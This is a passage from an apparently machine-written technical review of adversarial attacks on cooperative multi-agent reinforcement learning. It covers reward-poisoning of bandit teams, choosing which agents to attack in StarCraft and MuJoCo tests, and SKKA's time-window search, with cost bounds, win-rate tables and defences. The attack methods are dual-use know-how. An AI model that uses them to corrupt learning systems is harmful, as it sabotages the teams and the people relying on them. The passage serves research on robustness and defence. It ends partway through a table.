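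*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) varied the attack budget in a small problem with one agent that could not tell for certain which of two environments it was in. The agent's loss grew until the budget reached 0.711, then stayed at about 44% of the highest value the agent could expect without an attack.

### Misleading a team through one member's rewards

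In a multi-armed bandit, which is simpler still, an agent repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. The agent's choices don't change the situation in later rounds, so mathematicians can prove how large a budget an attack needs. In a cooperative bandit, M agents face the same arms and share what they observe. The standard measure of performance is regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. Over T rounds, cooperation cuts the team's total regret from order MK log T to order K log T.

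Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, asked whether this sharing also lets an attacker mislead everyone through a few members. Their attacker changes the rewards that a compromised agent observes while the agents are still learning. One false reward enters the shared average and can influence every agent's later choices. Hu and Zhang attacked teams that had finished training. Changing rewards would have no effect on a trained QMIX team, because it no longer learns from them.

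The main target was CO-UCB, in which the agents pool their rewards after every round. Each agent adds a bonus to every arm's pooled average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is √(α log t / 2n), where t is the round, n is the number of times the whole team has tried the arm, and α controls how much the agents explore. Rarely tried arms have large bonuses, so the agents keep returning to them.

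The attacker wants the whole team to choose the worst arm, and compromises one agent, which may be any of them. Whenever that agent picks another arm, the attacker lowers its reward until the pooled average for that arm is below the target arm's average by at least a fixed margin Δ₀, plus an allowance for chance. The agents will try the arm again only if its bonus makes up for the margin, which requires √(α log t / 2n) ≥ Δ₀. So the team as a whole tries each of the other arms at most about

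α log T / (2Δ₀²)

times. On each of these occasions, the attacker has to remove roughly the difference between that arm's average and the target's, plus Δ₀. Summed over the arms, the cost is of order K log T, and the number of agents does not appear in it.

Cost here means the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards, so comparing it with a count of agent-steps requires a conversion. One experiment had 20 agents, 20 arms and 100,000 rounds, with α = 4 and Δ₀ = 0.1. The limit above comes to about 2,300 tries per arm, or 43,700 for the 19 arms other than the target. The agents pool their data and so make the same choices, so these tries take about 2,200 rounds. Altering one agent in those rounds gives F of about 0.001, far below the F of any of the StarCraft attacks.

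Keeping F low requires very large changes, because the compromised agent's false reward has to cancel out the true rewards that the other 19 agents report in the same round. If an arm yields 1 point more than the target, the attacker must lower a single reward by about 20 × 1.1 = 22 points. In the experiment, average rewards lay between 0 and 5, and individual rewards usually varied by about 0.1 around them, so a simple check for absurd values would catch this. Zuo and colleagues place no limit on the size of a single change, and their result depends on this assumption as much as on the sharing.

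The proof also assumes that the attacker sees every agent's true rewards, that messages between agents always arrive and that the agents suspect nothing. The attacker does not need to know the arms' true averages, and can set in advance the probability that the result holds. In the experiment, attacking one agent misled the team almost as well as attacking all 20 and used nearly the same total attack budget.

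Zuo and colleagues extended the attack to two other designs. In one, agents communicate only rarely, and the attack cost is still of order K log T. In the other, a leader explores and the rest follow its choice, so the attacker compromises the leader. When all members play the same role, the choice of victim does not matter.

### When the agents have different options

The low-budget attack can fail if the agents don't all have the same arms. Suppose Agent 1 can choose arms 1, 2 and 3, Agent 2 can choose only arms 1 and 2, and the attacker wants Agent 1 to choose arm 3, the worst. Agent 2 keeps trying the two better arms and reporting their rewards to Agent 1. Zuo and colleagues prove that the attacker's budget must then grow in proportion to T.

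They therefore gave the attacker the different goal of keeping as many agents as possible away from their best arms. Some pairs of agents can't be misled together with a small attack budget. If Agent 1 has arms 1 and 2 and Agent 2 has arms 2 and 3, the attacker has to push Agent 1 onto arm 2, and Agent 2 then learns from Agent 1's reports that arm 2, its best arm, is good. In general, two agents conflict if removing both their best arms would leave either of them with nothing to choose.

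To find a large group without conflicts, Zuo and colleagues sort the agents into sets by their best arm and add the largest sets first, skipping any that conflict with those already chosen. They state that this always finds at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many agents as the largest possible group has. This fails in a small example with five arms, numbered from best to worst. Three agents have arms {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, and there are two agents for each of {2, 5}, {3, 5} and {4, 5}. The method first chooses the three agents that prefer arm 1. It then stops, because making arm 2, 3 or 4 look bad as well would leave one of these agents without an alternative. Yet the attacker could mislead the other six by making arms 2, 3 and 4 look worse than arm 5. The proof relies on a guarantee for choosing a limited number of items when no choice rules out another, but here choosing one set can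 rule out others.

The attacker next chooses which agents to compromise, and needs only one for each arm it wants to suppress. It picks the agent whose next-best alternative is the least attractive, because that agent returns to the suppressed arm most often and gives the attacker the most chances to alter a reward. The attack budget is of order log T for each suppressed arm, however many agents the attack misleads.

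This attacker needs to know the ranking of the arms. If it doesn't, it can first raise rewards so that the agents try every arm, about 1,200 times each in the experiment's settings, and then start the attack. Learning the ranking increases the attack cost and may require access to more agents, because the compromised agents must together have every arm. In tests with 20 agents that each had five of the 20 arms, both versions of the attack caused more regret when they selected a group without conflicts than when they did not. The average attack cost per round fell towards zero.

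### Later bounds and defences

Zuo and colleagues could not tell whether their attack used the smallest possible budget, because they knew of no lower bound even for one agent. For a single agent that uses the same kind of bonus rule, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that any successful attack needs a budget at least on the order of √(log T), and gives an attack that nearly achieves this bound. At T = 100,000, log T is about 11.5 and its square root about 3.4. The attack on teams may therefore use a larger budget than it needs, but the single-agent proof doesn't establish this for teams.

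Attacks are harder when rewards must stay within a fixed range, which would rule out the 22-point change. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies this case for a single agent that starts with a log of past data, which the attacker alters. To succeed with a budget of the lowest possible order, the attacker must use a fixed share of it on the target arm, because making the other arms look worse is not enough.

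A lower bound can also give the damage that a given budget guarantees. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that an attacker who can change rewards by a total of C can force regret of order KC on any bandit algorithm, provided that there are more than KC rounds. If C grows only like log T, that regret is small compared with T. The attack by Zuo and colleagues causes regret proportional to T with a budget of that size, so the weakness lies in the learning rule, and a better rule can remove it.

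*Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides such a rule. Agents choose arms at random, with probabilities that stay fixed over long blocks of rounds, and share their results only at the end of each block. They never give up on an arm completely, so they can recover from false low rewards. When all agents have the same arms, corruption adds regret of order C at most, regardless of the number of agents. When they don't, this bound rises by a factor of L/L_min, where L is the size of the team and L_min is the number of agents that can use the least accessible arm. The proof does not directly cover the 2023 attack, because it assumes that the adversary sets the false rewards before the agents choose, whereas the 2023 attacker sees their choices first.

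Hu, Wang and Chen (2025; a different Hu from the one who attacked StarCraft teams), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, relied on the attacker having compromised only a few agents. Each agent collects its neighbours' averages for an arm, discards the highest and the lowest, and averages the rest. If the share of compromised neighbours is no more than a chosen limit α, which must be below one half, the agents' regret does not depend on C. This α is unrelated to the exploration setting in CO-UCB. A higher α raises the regret bound, which contains the factor 1/(1 − 2α). This factor is 2.5 at α = 0.3 and 10 at α = 0.45.

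In a simulation with 3 of 10 agents under attack, this method had lower regret than all the rival methods, including an earlier defence whose regret grew almost in proportion to time. The gain from cooperating was less clear in a second test, where two agents sent false information to their neighbours and agents that ignored one another did about as well.

What the agents share may matter too. In *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, Shi (2026) derives a penalty that is up to N times larger for a team of N agents if they exchange raw observations instead of running totals or recommendations. The difference between raw observations and totals may only reflect how the proof counts copies of the same data. Every message arrives in Shi's model, so an agent that adds up all the raw observations has the same averages as one that receives the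 totals. Shi's other main result doesn't depend on this comparison. If the attacker's budget is proportional to the total number of observations, no team can learn from the corrupted data alone, but a limited number of verified observations restores learning. The number needed is roughly proportional to K/Δ², where K is the number of arms and Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other.

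## Searching for the agents whose failure costs most

An attacker can mislead a cooperative bandit team through almost any member because the agents pool their data, but the members of a trained StarCraft team are not interchangeable in this way. Hu and Zhang fixed their victims in advance, and their results on 1c3s5z depended heavily on which agents they chose. Two other groups built attacks that search for the victims. Both attacks limit how many agents they alter at a time, but they run at every step.

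### Choosing the victims and their actions together

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call their method RTCA. It looks for the critical agents, meaning those whose actions affect the team most at a given step, so the victims can change from one step to the next. At each step the attacker solves

minimise Q̃(s, a_V, a_−V) over the victims V and their actions a_V.

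Here s is the full state, a_−V are the actions that the other agents choose, and Q̃ is a learned estimate of the team's future reward. The attacker sets the number of victims beforehand. The search method is differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by combining them:

1. The attacker writes each candidate as a row of numbers, with the victims first and then an action for each. With one victim, (3, 4) means that Agent 3 takes action 4. The search starts from 400 random candidates.
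2. For each candidate, the attacker picks three others at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third. From (1, 6), (7, 2) and (3, 6), this gives (1 + 0.5 × 4, 6 − 0.5 × 4) = (3, 4).
3. The attacker mixes the new row with the current candidate, taking some entries from each, and scores the mixture with Q̃. If it scores lower than the current candidate, it replaces it.
4. After a set number of rounds, the attacker uses the candidate with the lowest score.

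Zhou and Liu took these settings from an attack that fools image classifiers by changing a single pixel. Averaging makes sense for a pixel's position and colour, but agent and action numbers are only labels. Agent 3 is not meaningfully halfway between Agents 1 and 5, so step 2 is little more than a random guess.

In these experiments the weakness hardly matters, because there are few options to search. On 8m or 3s5z, eight agents with up to 13 useful actions each give at most 104 options for one victim, fewer than the 400 starting candidates. Two victims give up to 4,732. Zhou and Liu also tried populations of 10 and 1,000 on 3s5z. With one victim, the team won 39% of its battles when the attack used the smallest population, 32% with the standard one and 29% with the largest, while the running time rose from 31 to 170 seconds. The attack's strength therefore depends mainly on the score it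 minimises rather than on how thoroughly it searches.

That score comes from Sarsa, a learning rule that moves Q̃(s, a) towards r + γQ̃(s′, a′), where a′ is the joint action the team took next, rather than the best one available as in QMIX. The team takes occasional random actions while the attacker collects data, so the data include some mistakes and their consequences.

In the last stage, the attacker tries to make the victims take the chosen actions. It calculates how each number in a victim's observation affects the probabilities of the chosen action and of the action the victim would otherwise take. It then shifts each number by at most 0.1 in the direction that favors the chosen action. This single-step method is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it requires white-box access to the victim's network. The victim may still not take the chosen action, and Zhou and Liu don't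 report how often it did.

### Win rates with one and two victims

Zhou and Liu compared RTCA with random noise and four other attacks on QMIX and VDN teams, using four SMAC maps. FGSM alone and PGD, its 20-step version, push a victim away from its normal action without considering the team. ATLA trains an attacker to output the false observations directly. PAAD trains one network to pick harmful actions and another to induce them. For every attack except RTCA, Zhou and Liu picked new victims at random at each step. The table gives the QMIX team's win rate under each attack except noise and ATLA, which did little damage.

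| Map | Victims per step | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PAAD | RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 1 | 97% | 90% | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| 8m | 2 | 97% | 42% | 52% | 52% | 29% |
| 2s3z | 1 | 97% | 65% | 65% | 87% | 52% |
| 2s3z | 2 | 97% | 13% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| 3s5z | 1 | 90% | 65% | 61% | 65% | 32% |
| 3s5z | 2 | 90% | 13% | 19% | 10% | 0% |
| 3s6z | 1 | 90% | 61% | 55% | 48% | 35% |
| 3s6z | 2 | 90% | 6% | 10% | 16% | 6% |

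Win rates were lowest, or tied for lowest, under RTCA in seven of the eight rows. Each figure comes from only 32 battles, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and PAAD's lead on 8m amounts to about two battles. The gap on 3s5z with one victim is less likely to be luck, and it was also large for the VDN team, which won 6% of battles against RTCA and 23% against the next best attack. Choosing which agents to attack seems to help more on a map with two types of unit than on 8m, where all the Marines do the same job.

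The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of victim choice, because the baselines also used a different method to choose actions than RTCA. A fairer baseline would have attacked random agents with the actions that Q̃ rates worst for them, or attacked one well-chosen agent throughout the battle.

Attacking one fixed agent may do more damage than switching between agents, as RTCA does. On 2s3z, Lin and colleagues cut the win rate to 0% in 2020 by altering one Stalker's observations throughout the battle, while RTCA left the team winning 52%. If RTCA's observations had the same 96 features, its limit would allow a total change of up to 9.6, more than the earlier attack's average of 8.3. On 8m, Hu and Zhang brought the win rate below 1% by changing only 5 to 7 of one Marine's actions. These are loose comparisons because the teams and the attackers' powers differ. RTCA may lose some of its effect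 each time it switches agents, because a Stalker that has walked away can return to the fight once it receives true observations again.

Zhou and Liu also raised the number of victims on 3s5z to four, six and all eight agents. The team then lost every battle under both attacks, so the attacks can be compared only by reward, where a lower reward means a stronger attack.

| Victims per step | QMIX reward, RTCA | QMIX reward, PAAD | VDN reward, RTCA | VDN reward, PAAD |
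|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.52 | 19.52 | 19.22 | 19.22 |
| 1 | 16.35 | 18.19 | 14.25 | 17.49 |
| 2 | 12.70 | 13.23 | 9.71 | 11.95 |
| 4 | 10.26 | 10.58 | 7.57 | 8.29 |
| 6 | 9.14 | 8.37 | 6.76 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 9.13 | 8.26 | 6.02 | 4.86 |

When all eight agents are attacked, there are no victims to choose, and PAAD does more damage than RTCA. This suggests that RTCA's lead with one or two victims comes from choosing them well rather than from better actions. However, PAAD has an advantage at eight because Zhou and Liu trained it with all the agents as victims, and they did not test a version trained for one or two.

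### Choosing victims with a model of the environment

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, present what they call the first strategy for selecting victims. Zhou and Liu claim to have the first testing framework with varying victims, and they list Pham and colleagues' attack among those with fixed victims. They cite the paper under an earlier title, so they may have been describing a version without the selection strategy.

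The method, c-MBA, doesn't estimate the team's future reward. It aims for a failure state, a situation in which the team earns little. For a simulated walking robot, this might be a height of zero, which means that the robot has fallen. If the attacker doesn't know the task well enough to name such a state, it takes the one that followed the lowest reward in its recorded data. It also trains a network f on about a million recorded steps to predict the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. At each step it looks for small changes to the victims' observations that minimise

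d(f(s, a), s_fail),

the distance between the predicted next state and the failure state.

Choosing the best victims exactly would require a yes-or-no variable for every agent, which is the mixed integer problem that Hu and Zhang described, reduced to a single step. Pham and colleagues replace these variables with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A small network produces the weights from the current state, and each agent's observation change is multiplied by its weight. The attacker adjusts the changes and the weights together by gradient steps, then applies the full changes to the agents with the largest weights. In a stronger version, the attacker then runs the basic attack again on only those agents.

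The tests used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with a separate agent controlling each limb or joint. One robot, a runner called HalfCheetah, had six agents, one per joint. When the attack could change each number in an observation by at most 0.05, learned selection of the agents to attack reduced the reward 80% more than random selection, 33% more than attacking fixed agents, and 35% more than greedy search. When only two agents controlled HalfCheetah, learned selection did about as well as random selection.

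The figures for Ant, a four-legged robot, are less clear. Pham and colleagues report an extra reduction of up to 267% over random selection, but elsewhere they give 267% as the gain from the stronger version of their method over the simpler one. They report a gain of up to 30% over attacking a fixed agent.

Random and greedy selection did worse than the best fixed agent in most cases. This supports the suspicion that changing victims can make an attack less damaging. It also suggests that RTCA's rivals on StarCraft might have done better if they hadn't had to change victims at random at every step. However, these gains may not carry over to StarCraft, because the limbs of one robot are more tightly connected than soldiers in a battle, and a badly moved leg can tip over the whole body at once.

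### Whether the estimates rank the agents correctly

Both methods depend on a score to identify the agent whose failure would harm the team most. Lin and colleagues warned in 2020 that the team's own value estimate, the obvious choice of score, predicts the reward poorly once a member misbehaves.

The structure of the estimate causes a further problem. VDN adds up the agents' Q-values, so changing Agent i's action from a* to a changes the team value by exactly

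Q_i(a) − Q_i(a*).

An attacker who minimises this value always picks the agent with the widest gap between its best and worst Q-values, and makes it take its lowest-Q action. This is the 2017 timing rule of Lin and colleagues, used to choose agents instead of time steps. In QMIX, the mixing weights affect which agent the attacker picks, but a higher Q-value can never lower the team value, so the victims' lowest-Q actions still give the lowest team value. With either estimate, searching over actions only leads back to the rule that Hu and Zhang's counterexample defeats.

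Zhou and Liu tested RTCA with the team's own value in place of the Sarsa estimate. The table shows how often the team won with one agent attacked per step.

| Map | QMIX team, own value | QMIX team, Sarsa | VDN team, own value | VDN team, Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 74% | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| 2s3z | 52% | 52% | 87% | 52% |
| 3s5z | 48% | 32% | 42% | 6% |
| 3s6z | 39% | 35% | not tested | not tested |

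VDN's own value estimate was a poor guide to which agents to attack. On 2s3z, the team still won 87% of games when the attack targeted the agents this estimate picked, compared with 90% without any attack and 45% when FGSM attacked random agents. QMIX's own estimate worked about as well as the Sarsa estimate, except perhaps on 3s5z. So a team's own estimate can be useful, depending on how the team combines its members' values.

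The Sarsa estimate has problems too. Zhou and Liu attacked each team using an estimate trained on the other team's play. On 8m with one victim, the VDN team won 68% of games when the attack used the estimate trained on its own play, but only 29% when the attack used the one trained on the QMIX team's play. The borrowed estimate should not have made the attack that much stronger if the VDN team's own estimate had ranked its members correctly. On 3s5z, the borrowed estimates made the attack somewhat weaker against both teams, as expected.

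Even an accurate estimate would share the weakness of the Q-value rules in Hu and Zhang's small games, because Q̃ does not account for the attacker's later changes. *SAJA*, a later attack from the same group, acknowledges this. Its theorem bounds the difference between the one-step attack and the best possible one, but assumes that the value network is accurate within a fixed error for every state and joint action, which is hardest to achieve in the unusual situations an attack creates. Because imperfect value networks give poor guidance, *SAJA* also adds a term that rewards moving the agents' actions away from their normal ones. It selects its victims at random.

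At each step, the greedy search in c-MBA tried every possible set of victims and kept the one whose predicted next state was closest to failure. Learned selection did better while aiming at the same one-step target. This suggests that the set that looks most damaging one step ahead is often not the most damaging over the rest of the episode, though imperfect optimisation could also explain the difference.

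Teammates may also compensate after a mistake, which a one-step prediction leaves out. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends an attack on teams that must respect safety limits with a term for this reaction, called cooperative resistance. In its tests, the term reduced the mismatch between the unattacked agents' predicted and actual responses.

A simulator would allow a direct test of the ranking. An experimenter could save a state reached during an attack, force a harmful action on each agent in turn, and play each battle to the end with the attack continuing. Comparing the losses with the scores would show whether the ranking was right. Neither Zhou and Liu nor Pham and colleagues report such a test, so win rates are the only evidence that either method finds the most critical agents.

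### Continuous actions and later comparisons

RTCA needs a list of actions to search, but a robot arm or a vehicle can choose any force or angle in a range. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to such continuous actions in *Adversarial Attacks on Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models in Continuous Action Space*. They call an agent critical if a small disturbance to it greatly disturbs the whole system, and the critical agents can change over time. The attacker identifies these agents through their worst joint actions, combining gradient information with differential evolution and Sarsa, and then alters their observations to induce those actions. Zhou and colleagues report that this attack had stronger effects than existing ones on teams trained with two algorithms in three environments, two of them related to industry.

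The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this attack AMCA. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* uses AMCA as a baseline for its own attacker, which learns which agent to alter at each step. All the attacks ran at every step against QMIX teams that won every battle on 8m and bane_vs_bane when not attacked. On 8m, the team won 17% of battles under AMCA, 0% under the learned selection, and 6% under random noise on all eight agents. On bane_vs_bane, it won 30% under AMCA, 22% under the learned selection, and 16% under random noise on all 24 agents. The learned selection also needed smaller changes. On 8m, it changed no number in an observation by more than 0.12, compared with 0.21 for AMCA.

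AMCA did more damage than two attacks on a fixed agent in all six environments that recorded wins. This is weak evidence that choosing which agents to attack helps, because the fixed-agent attacks look poorly tuned. One of them directly controlled a Marine's actions throughout the battle on 8m, yet the team still won 25% of the time, far more than under Hu and Zhang's sparse attack on one Marine. The 2025 paper also criticises AMCA for ignoring the current state when it selects victims. That is hard to reconcile with RTCA, which repeats its search at every step using a score that depends on the state. The paper's other objection, that an attacker with only black-box access cannot read the team's value function, is sounder. RTCA can learn a substitute from recorded play, but it still needs the victims' networks to compute its false observations.

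Other recent results suggest that selection matters most when the attacker can reach few agents. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an attack that selects its victims with one that alters random agents. In some tasks, the random attack was stronger when both altered the whole team, but it became the weaker of the two as the number of victims fell. The selecting attack remained strong only while it could alter at least half the agents.

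Large teams are harder for RTCA to search. Choosing two victims on 8m and an action for each gives 4,732 options. Choosing five victims in a team of 25 Marines and an action for each gives about 1.3 trillion, and a population of 400 would sample almost none of these. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both RTCA and c-MBA as limited to small-scale settings.

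## Finding the time window first and the agents second

RTCA and c-MBA attack at every step, choosing their victims each time. *Optimized Adversarial Tactics for Disrupting Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces SKKA (Search for Key steps and Key agents Attack), which first looks for one short stretch of the episode to attack, then for the agents to attack. Like Hu and Zhang's attacker, SKKA replaces the agents' actions, but it does not train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Instead, it uses a learned model to simulate how the episode would unfold under each candidate attack, then carries out the one that most changes the end of the episode.

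### Two sweeps through a predicted battle

The search needs a predictor and a score. The predictor is a small network that estimates the next state of the whole environment from its current state and all the agents' actions. Yang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 games played by the team they meant to attack. The attacker can feed each predicted state to the agents' own networks to get their next actions, and so simulate a whole battle without running the game.

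The score, T, describes how an episode ended. In SMAC, it is the number of surviving team members minus the number of surviving enemies, so a positive T means a win. In the other test, a navigation task, three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding. There, T is the sum of the agents' distances from the landmarks, so a higher T is worse for the team.

The search then runs as follows:

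1. The attacker plays out the episode in the predictor without interfering and records the final score, T₀.
2. For a window of m steps, the attacker tries every possible starting step. Each time, all the agents take their worst action inside the window and their normal action outside it.
3. The start that gives the largest |T − T₀| becomes the key step.
4. The attacker keeps this window and replays the episode once for each agent, with only that agent attacked. The agents whose failure leaves the worst score come first on the list, and longer battles break ties.
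5. In the real game, the attacker controls the first k agents on the list during the window.

In SMAC, the worst action is the one with the lowest Q-value. In the navigation task, where an action is a movement of any size and direction, the worst action is the reverse of the normal one. The method does not choose m or k, so the attacker has to set them.

On 2s3z, with m = 5, the first sweep chose step 12. In the second sweep, the only predicted defeat came from attacking Agent 1 alone, which gave a final score of −1. Attacking any other agent left the team ahead by one to four units. If the numbering follows the map's name, Agent 1 is a Stalker and Agent 2, which ranked fourth of five, is a Zealot. But Hu and Zhang's attack on what was probably a Zealot succeeded on this map. The two teams trained separately, so their members may have different roles. It is also possible for an agent to matter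 a great deal over a whole battle but very little in one short window.

The predictor, the score and the comparison with T₀ come from the critical point attack on single agents in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. That method tries every sequence of wrong actions over the next one or two steps, looks two or three steps ahead, and attacks if the score changes by more than a threshold. It defeated agents playing Pong and Breakout with two attacked steps and crashed a simulated racing car with one. SKKA needs no threshold because it takes the largest change, but it must predict to the end of the episode and considers only one wrong action per agent.

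The score is crude because it counts a unit with almost no health as much as an undamaged one. On the 3m map, T can take only seven values, so many windows must tie. Each new task also needs a new score. *Learning Key Steps to Attack Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* avoids hand-made rules by training an attacker to find the key steps, but it covers only single agents in Atari games.

### What the search costs

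Yang and colleagues argue that their method is far cheaper than learning an attack. They put the search space of a learned attack at

O(d^M × a^(N×M)),

where d is the state dimension, a the number of actions per agent, N the number of agents and M the length of the episode. They put their own at O(M × d^m) and call the first figure doubly exponential.

Neither formula measures what the methods compute. The first counts possible sequences of states and joint actions, which a reinforcement learner never lists. Its cost depends on how many episodes it plays in training. The expression is also only singly exponential, because its logarithm grows in proportion to M and N. The second formula makes SKKA look more expensive than it is. From a given state and set of actions, the predictor returns a single next state, so the search never branches into d^m possibilities. Counting the loops in the published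 algorithms gives

M + M² + NM = M(M + N + 1)

predictions: M for the unattacked episode, M² for the first sweep and NM for the second. A normal battle lasts about 45 steps on 2s3z, which makes about 2,300 predictions. On 25m, with battles of about 32 steps, it makes about 1,860.

The larger burden is collecting the data. On 2s3z, 10,000 games come to roughly 450,000 recorded steps, and each scenario needs its own predictor. SKKA may still take less computation than training an attacker, but Yang and colleagues give no running times and did not include a learned attack in their comparisons. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains a network to forecast the score of an attack from each time step, so that each score does not require fresh interaction with the environment.

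### Results with the whole team under attack

The main tests used QMIX teams on three SMAC maps. On one of them, 2s3z, the team won about 98% of its simulated battles when no agents were attacked. When SKKA controlled all five agents, the team won 91% after one attacked step, 74% after two, 56% after three, 13% after five and none after seven.

According to Yang and colleagues' abstract, attacking 5 to 15% of the time steps cuts the win rate from 99% to nearly 0%. On 2s3z, the team still won more than half the time when three steps, about 6% of the battle, were attacked, so only the upper end of that range has this effect. These attacks also controlled the entire team, which the abstract doesn't mention, so attacking seven steps with five agents amounts to 35 agent-steps.

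As one baseline, Yang and colleagues adapted the 2017 timing rule of Lin and colleagues by averaging the gap between action probabilities across the team and capping the number of attacked steps. Another baseline forced the actions with the lowest Q-values at random steps. The table shows the largest budget reported for each attack. Yang and colleagues measure concealment with F.

| Map | Attack on all agents | Attacked steps / battle length | F | Wins |
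|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | SKKA | 7 / 50.9 | 0.137 | 0% |
| 2s3z | Timing rule | 13 / 59.8 | 0.217 | 0% |
| 2s3z | Random steps | 30 / 75.7 | 0.396 | 1% |
| 3m | SKKA | 4 / 23.0 | 0.174 | 0% |
| 3m | Timing rule | 12 / 30.9 | 0.389 | 0.1% |
| 3m | Random steps | 20 / 48.2 | 0.415 | 4.5% |
| 25m | SKKA | 3 / 27.1 | 0.110 | 0% |
| 25m | Timing rule | 3 / 30.6 | 0.098 | 0% |
| 25m | Random steps | 7 / 36.9 | 0.190 | 3% |

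On 25m, the timing rule has the lower F, contrary to Yang and colleagues' statement that SKKA is the best concealed when win rates are very low. The two values differ only because the battles differed in length, as both attacks altered all 25 Marines at three steps, or 75 agent-steps. With only one attacked step, the team won 15% of battles against SKKA and 58% against the timing rule, so SKKA had found the better moment to attack.

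Comparing attacks with equal numbers of steps is the fairest test of timing. With seven attacked steps on 2s3z, the team won 0% of battles against SKKA, 19% against the timing rule and 35% when the steps were random. These differences are large even for small samples. Yang and colleagues describe 1,000 battles per attack, but the samples on this map were probably smaller, because SKKA's figures, including the average battle length, match those of an earlier test of 100 battles. No wins in 100 battles is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 3%.

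Part of SKKA's lead over attacking at random steps may come from its attacks being consecutive. An agent that walks the wrong way for seven steps in a row ends up further from the fight than one that can turn back between attacks. The StarCraft experiments did not include a baseline that attacked seven consecutive steps from a random start, which would have separated this effect from the effect of timing.

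### Results with fewer agents

The second sweep lets the attacker control fewer agents. The table adds the whole-team results for comparison.

| Map | Agents attacked | Steps per agent | Agent-steps | F | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 1 of 5 | 7 | 7 | 0.025 | 61% |
| 2s3z | 2 of 5 | 7 | 14 | 0.050 | 24% |
| 2s3z | 3 of 5 | 7 | 21 | 0.078 | 10% |
| 2s3z | 5 of 5 | 7 | 35 | 0.137 | 0% |
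| 3m | 1 of 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.058 | 27% |
| 3m | 2 of 3 | 4 | 8 | 0.128 | 2% |
| 3m | 3 of 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.174 | 0% |
| 25m | 1 of 25 | 20 | 20 | 0.020 | 64% |
| 25m | 5 of 25 | 10 | 50 | 0.047 | 3% |
| 25m | 10 of 25 | 4 | 40 | 0.051 | 0% |
| 25m | 25 of 25 | 3 | 75 | 0.110 | 0% |

Yang and colleagues' abstract also reports a win rate of about 3% when roughly 20% of the agents are attacked in 24% of the time steps, but it doesn't name the map. These figures match the attack on 25m that controlled five Marines for 10 of about 43 steps. Controlling ten Marines for four steps on the same map took fewer agent-steps (40 instead of 50) and left the team with no wins, although its F was slightly higher because the battles were shorter.

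Whether it is better to attack more agents or to attack for more steps differs between maps. On 2s3z, attacking all five agents for three steps (15 agent-steps) left the team winning 56% of games, while attacking two agents for seven steps (14 agent-steps) left it winning 24%. On 25m, the opposite holds at the extremes. Attacking one Marine for 20 steps left the team winning 64% of games, while attacking all 25 Marines for one step, only five agent-steps more, left it winning 15%. SKKA cannot make this trade-off because the attacker fixes m and k before the search begins, so an attacker with a limit on agent-steps would have to repeat the search for each combination.

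Choosing which agents to attack reduced the budget, but it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from the ranking. On 25m, with five Marines attacked for ten steps, the team won 3% of games against SKKA and 5% against the timing rule. Attacking five random Marines at 15 random steps was less effective, leaving the team with 29% wins, but that baseline differs in both timing and choice of agents. On 2s3z, the team still won 61% of games when one agent was attacked for seven steps, whereas Hu and Zhang's learned attack cut the win rate below 1% by changing about 11 of one Stalker's actions.

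### The navigation task

In the navigation task, the agents learned with MADDPG, a method that suits continuous actions. Episodes lasted 25 steps, and each attack used ten of them. In one episode, the search selected a window starting at step 9. After the attack ended, the agents headed back towards the landmarks, but the episode ended before they got as close as they normally would.

Attacking all three agents affected two-fifths of all agent-steps (F = 0.4). Over 1,000 starting positions, this raised the distance score by 84.4%, from 0.660 to 1.217, and cut the reward by 29.7%. Attacking one agent (F = 0.13) raised the score by 41.2% and cut the reward by 11.1%. The three-agent attack was hardly sparse, and the team still kept most of its reward.

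A much simpler attack, reversing one agent's actions in the last ten steps, needs no predictor. It lowered the reward by 13.1%, more than SKKA did, but raised the distance score by only 26.5%. The search maximises the change in the distance score, which leaves out collisions, although the agents also learn to avoid them. Yang and colleagues also define the score in two ways, once as the distance to each agent's designated landmark and once as the distance to the nearest one. Under the second definition, three agents crowded onto one landmark would get a perfect score while leaving the other two landmarks uncovered.

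### Choosing in sequence

SKKA picks the time window as if the attacker controlled the whole team, then picks which agents to attack within it. The best moment to attack every agent may not be the best moment to attack one. A hypothetical game with three agents and two steps shows how much the two can differ. Step 1 gives the team 10 points if Agent 1 or Agent 2 acts, and 1 more if Agent 3 acts. Step 2 gives 8 points if Agent 3 acts. An attacked agent does not act, and the window is one step long.

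Attacking every agent lowers the team's score by 11 points at step 1 and by 8 at step 2, so the first sweep selects step 1. At that step, attacking Agent 3 alone lowers the score by 1 point, and attacking either of the others alone doesn't lower it, so Agent 3 ranks first.

| Agents the attacker may control | SKKA's choice | Loss | Best choice | Loss |
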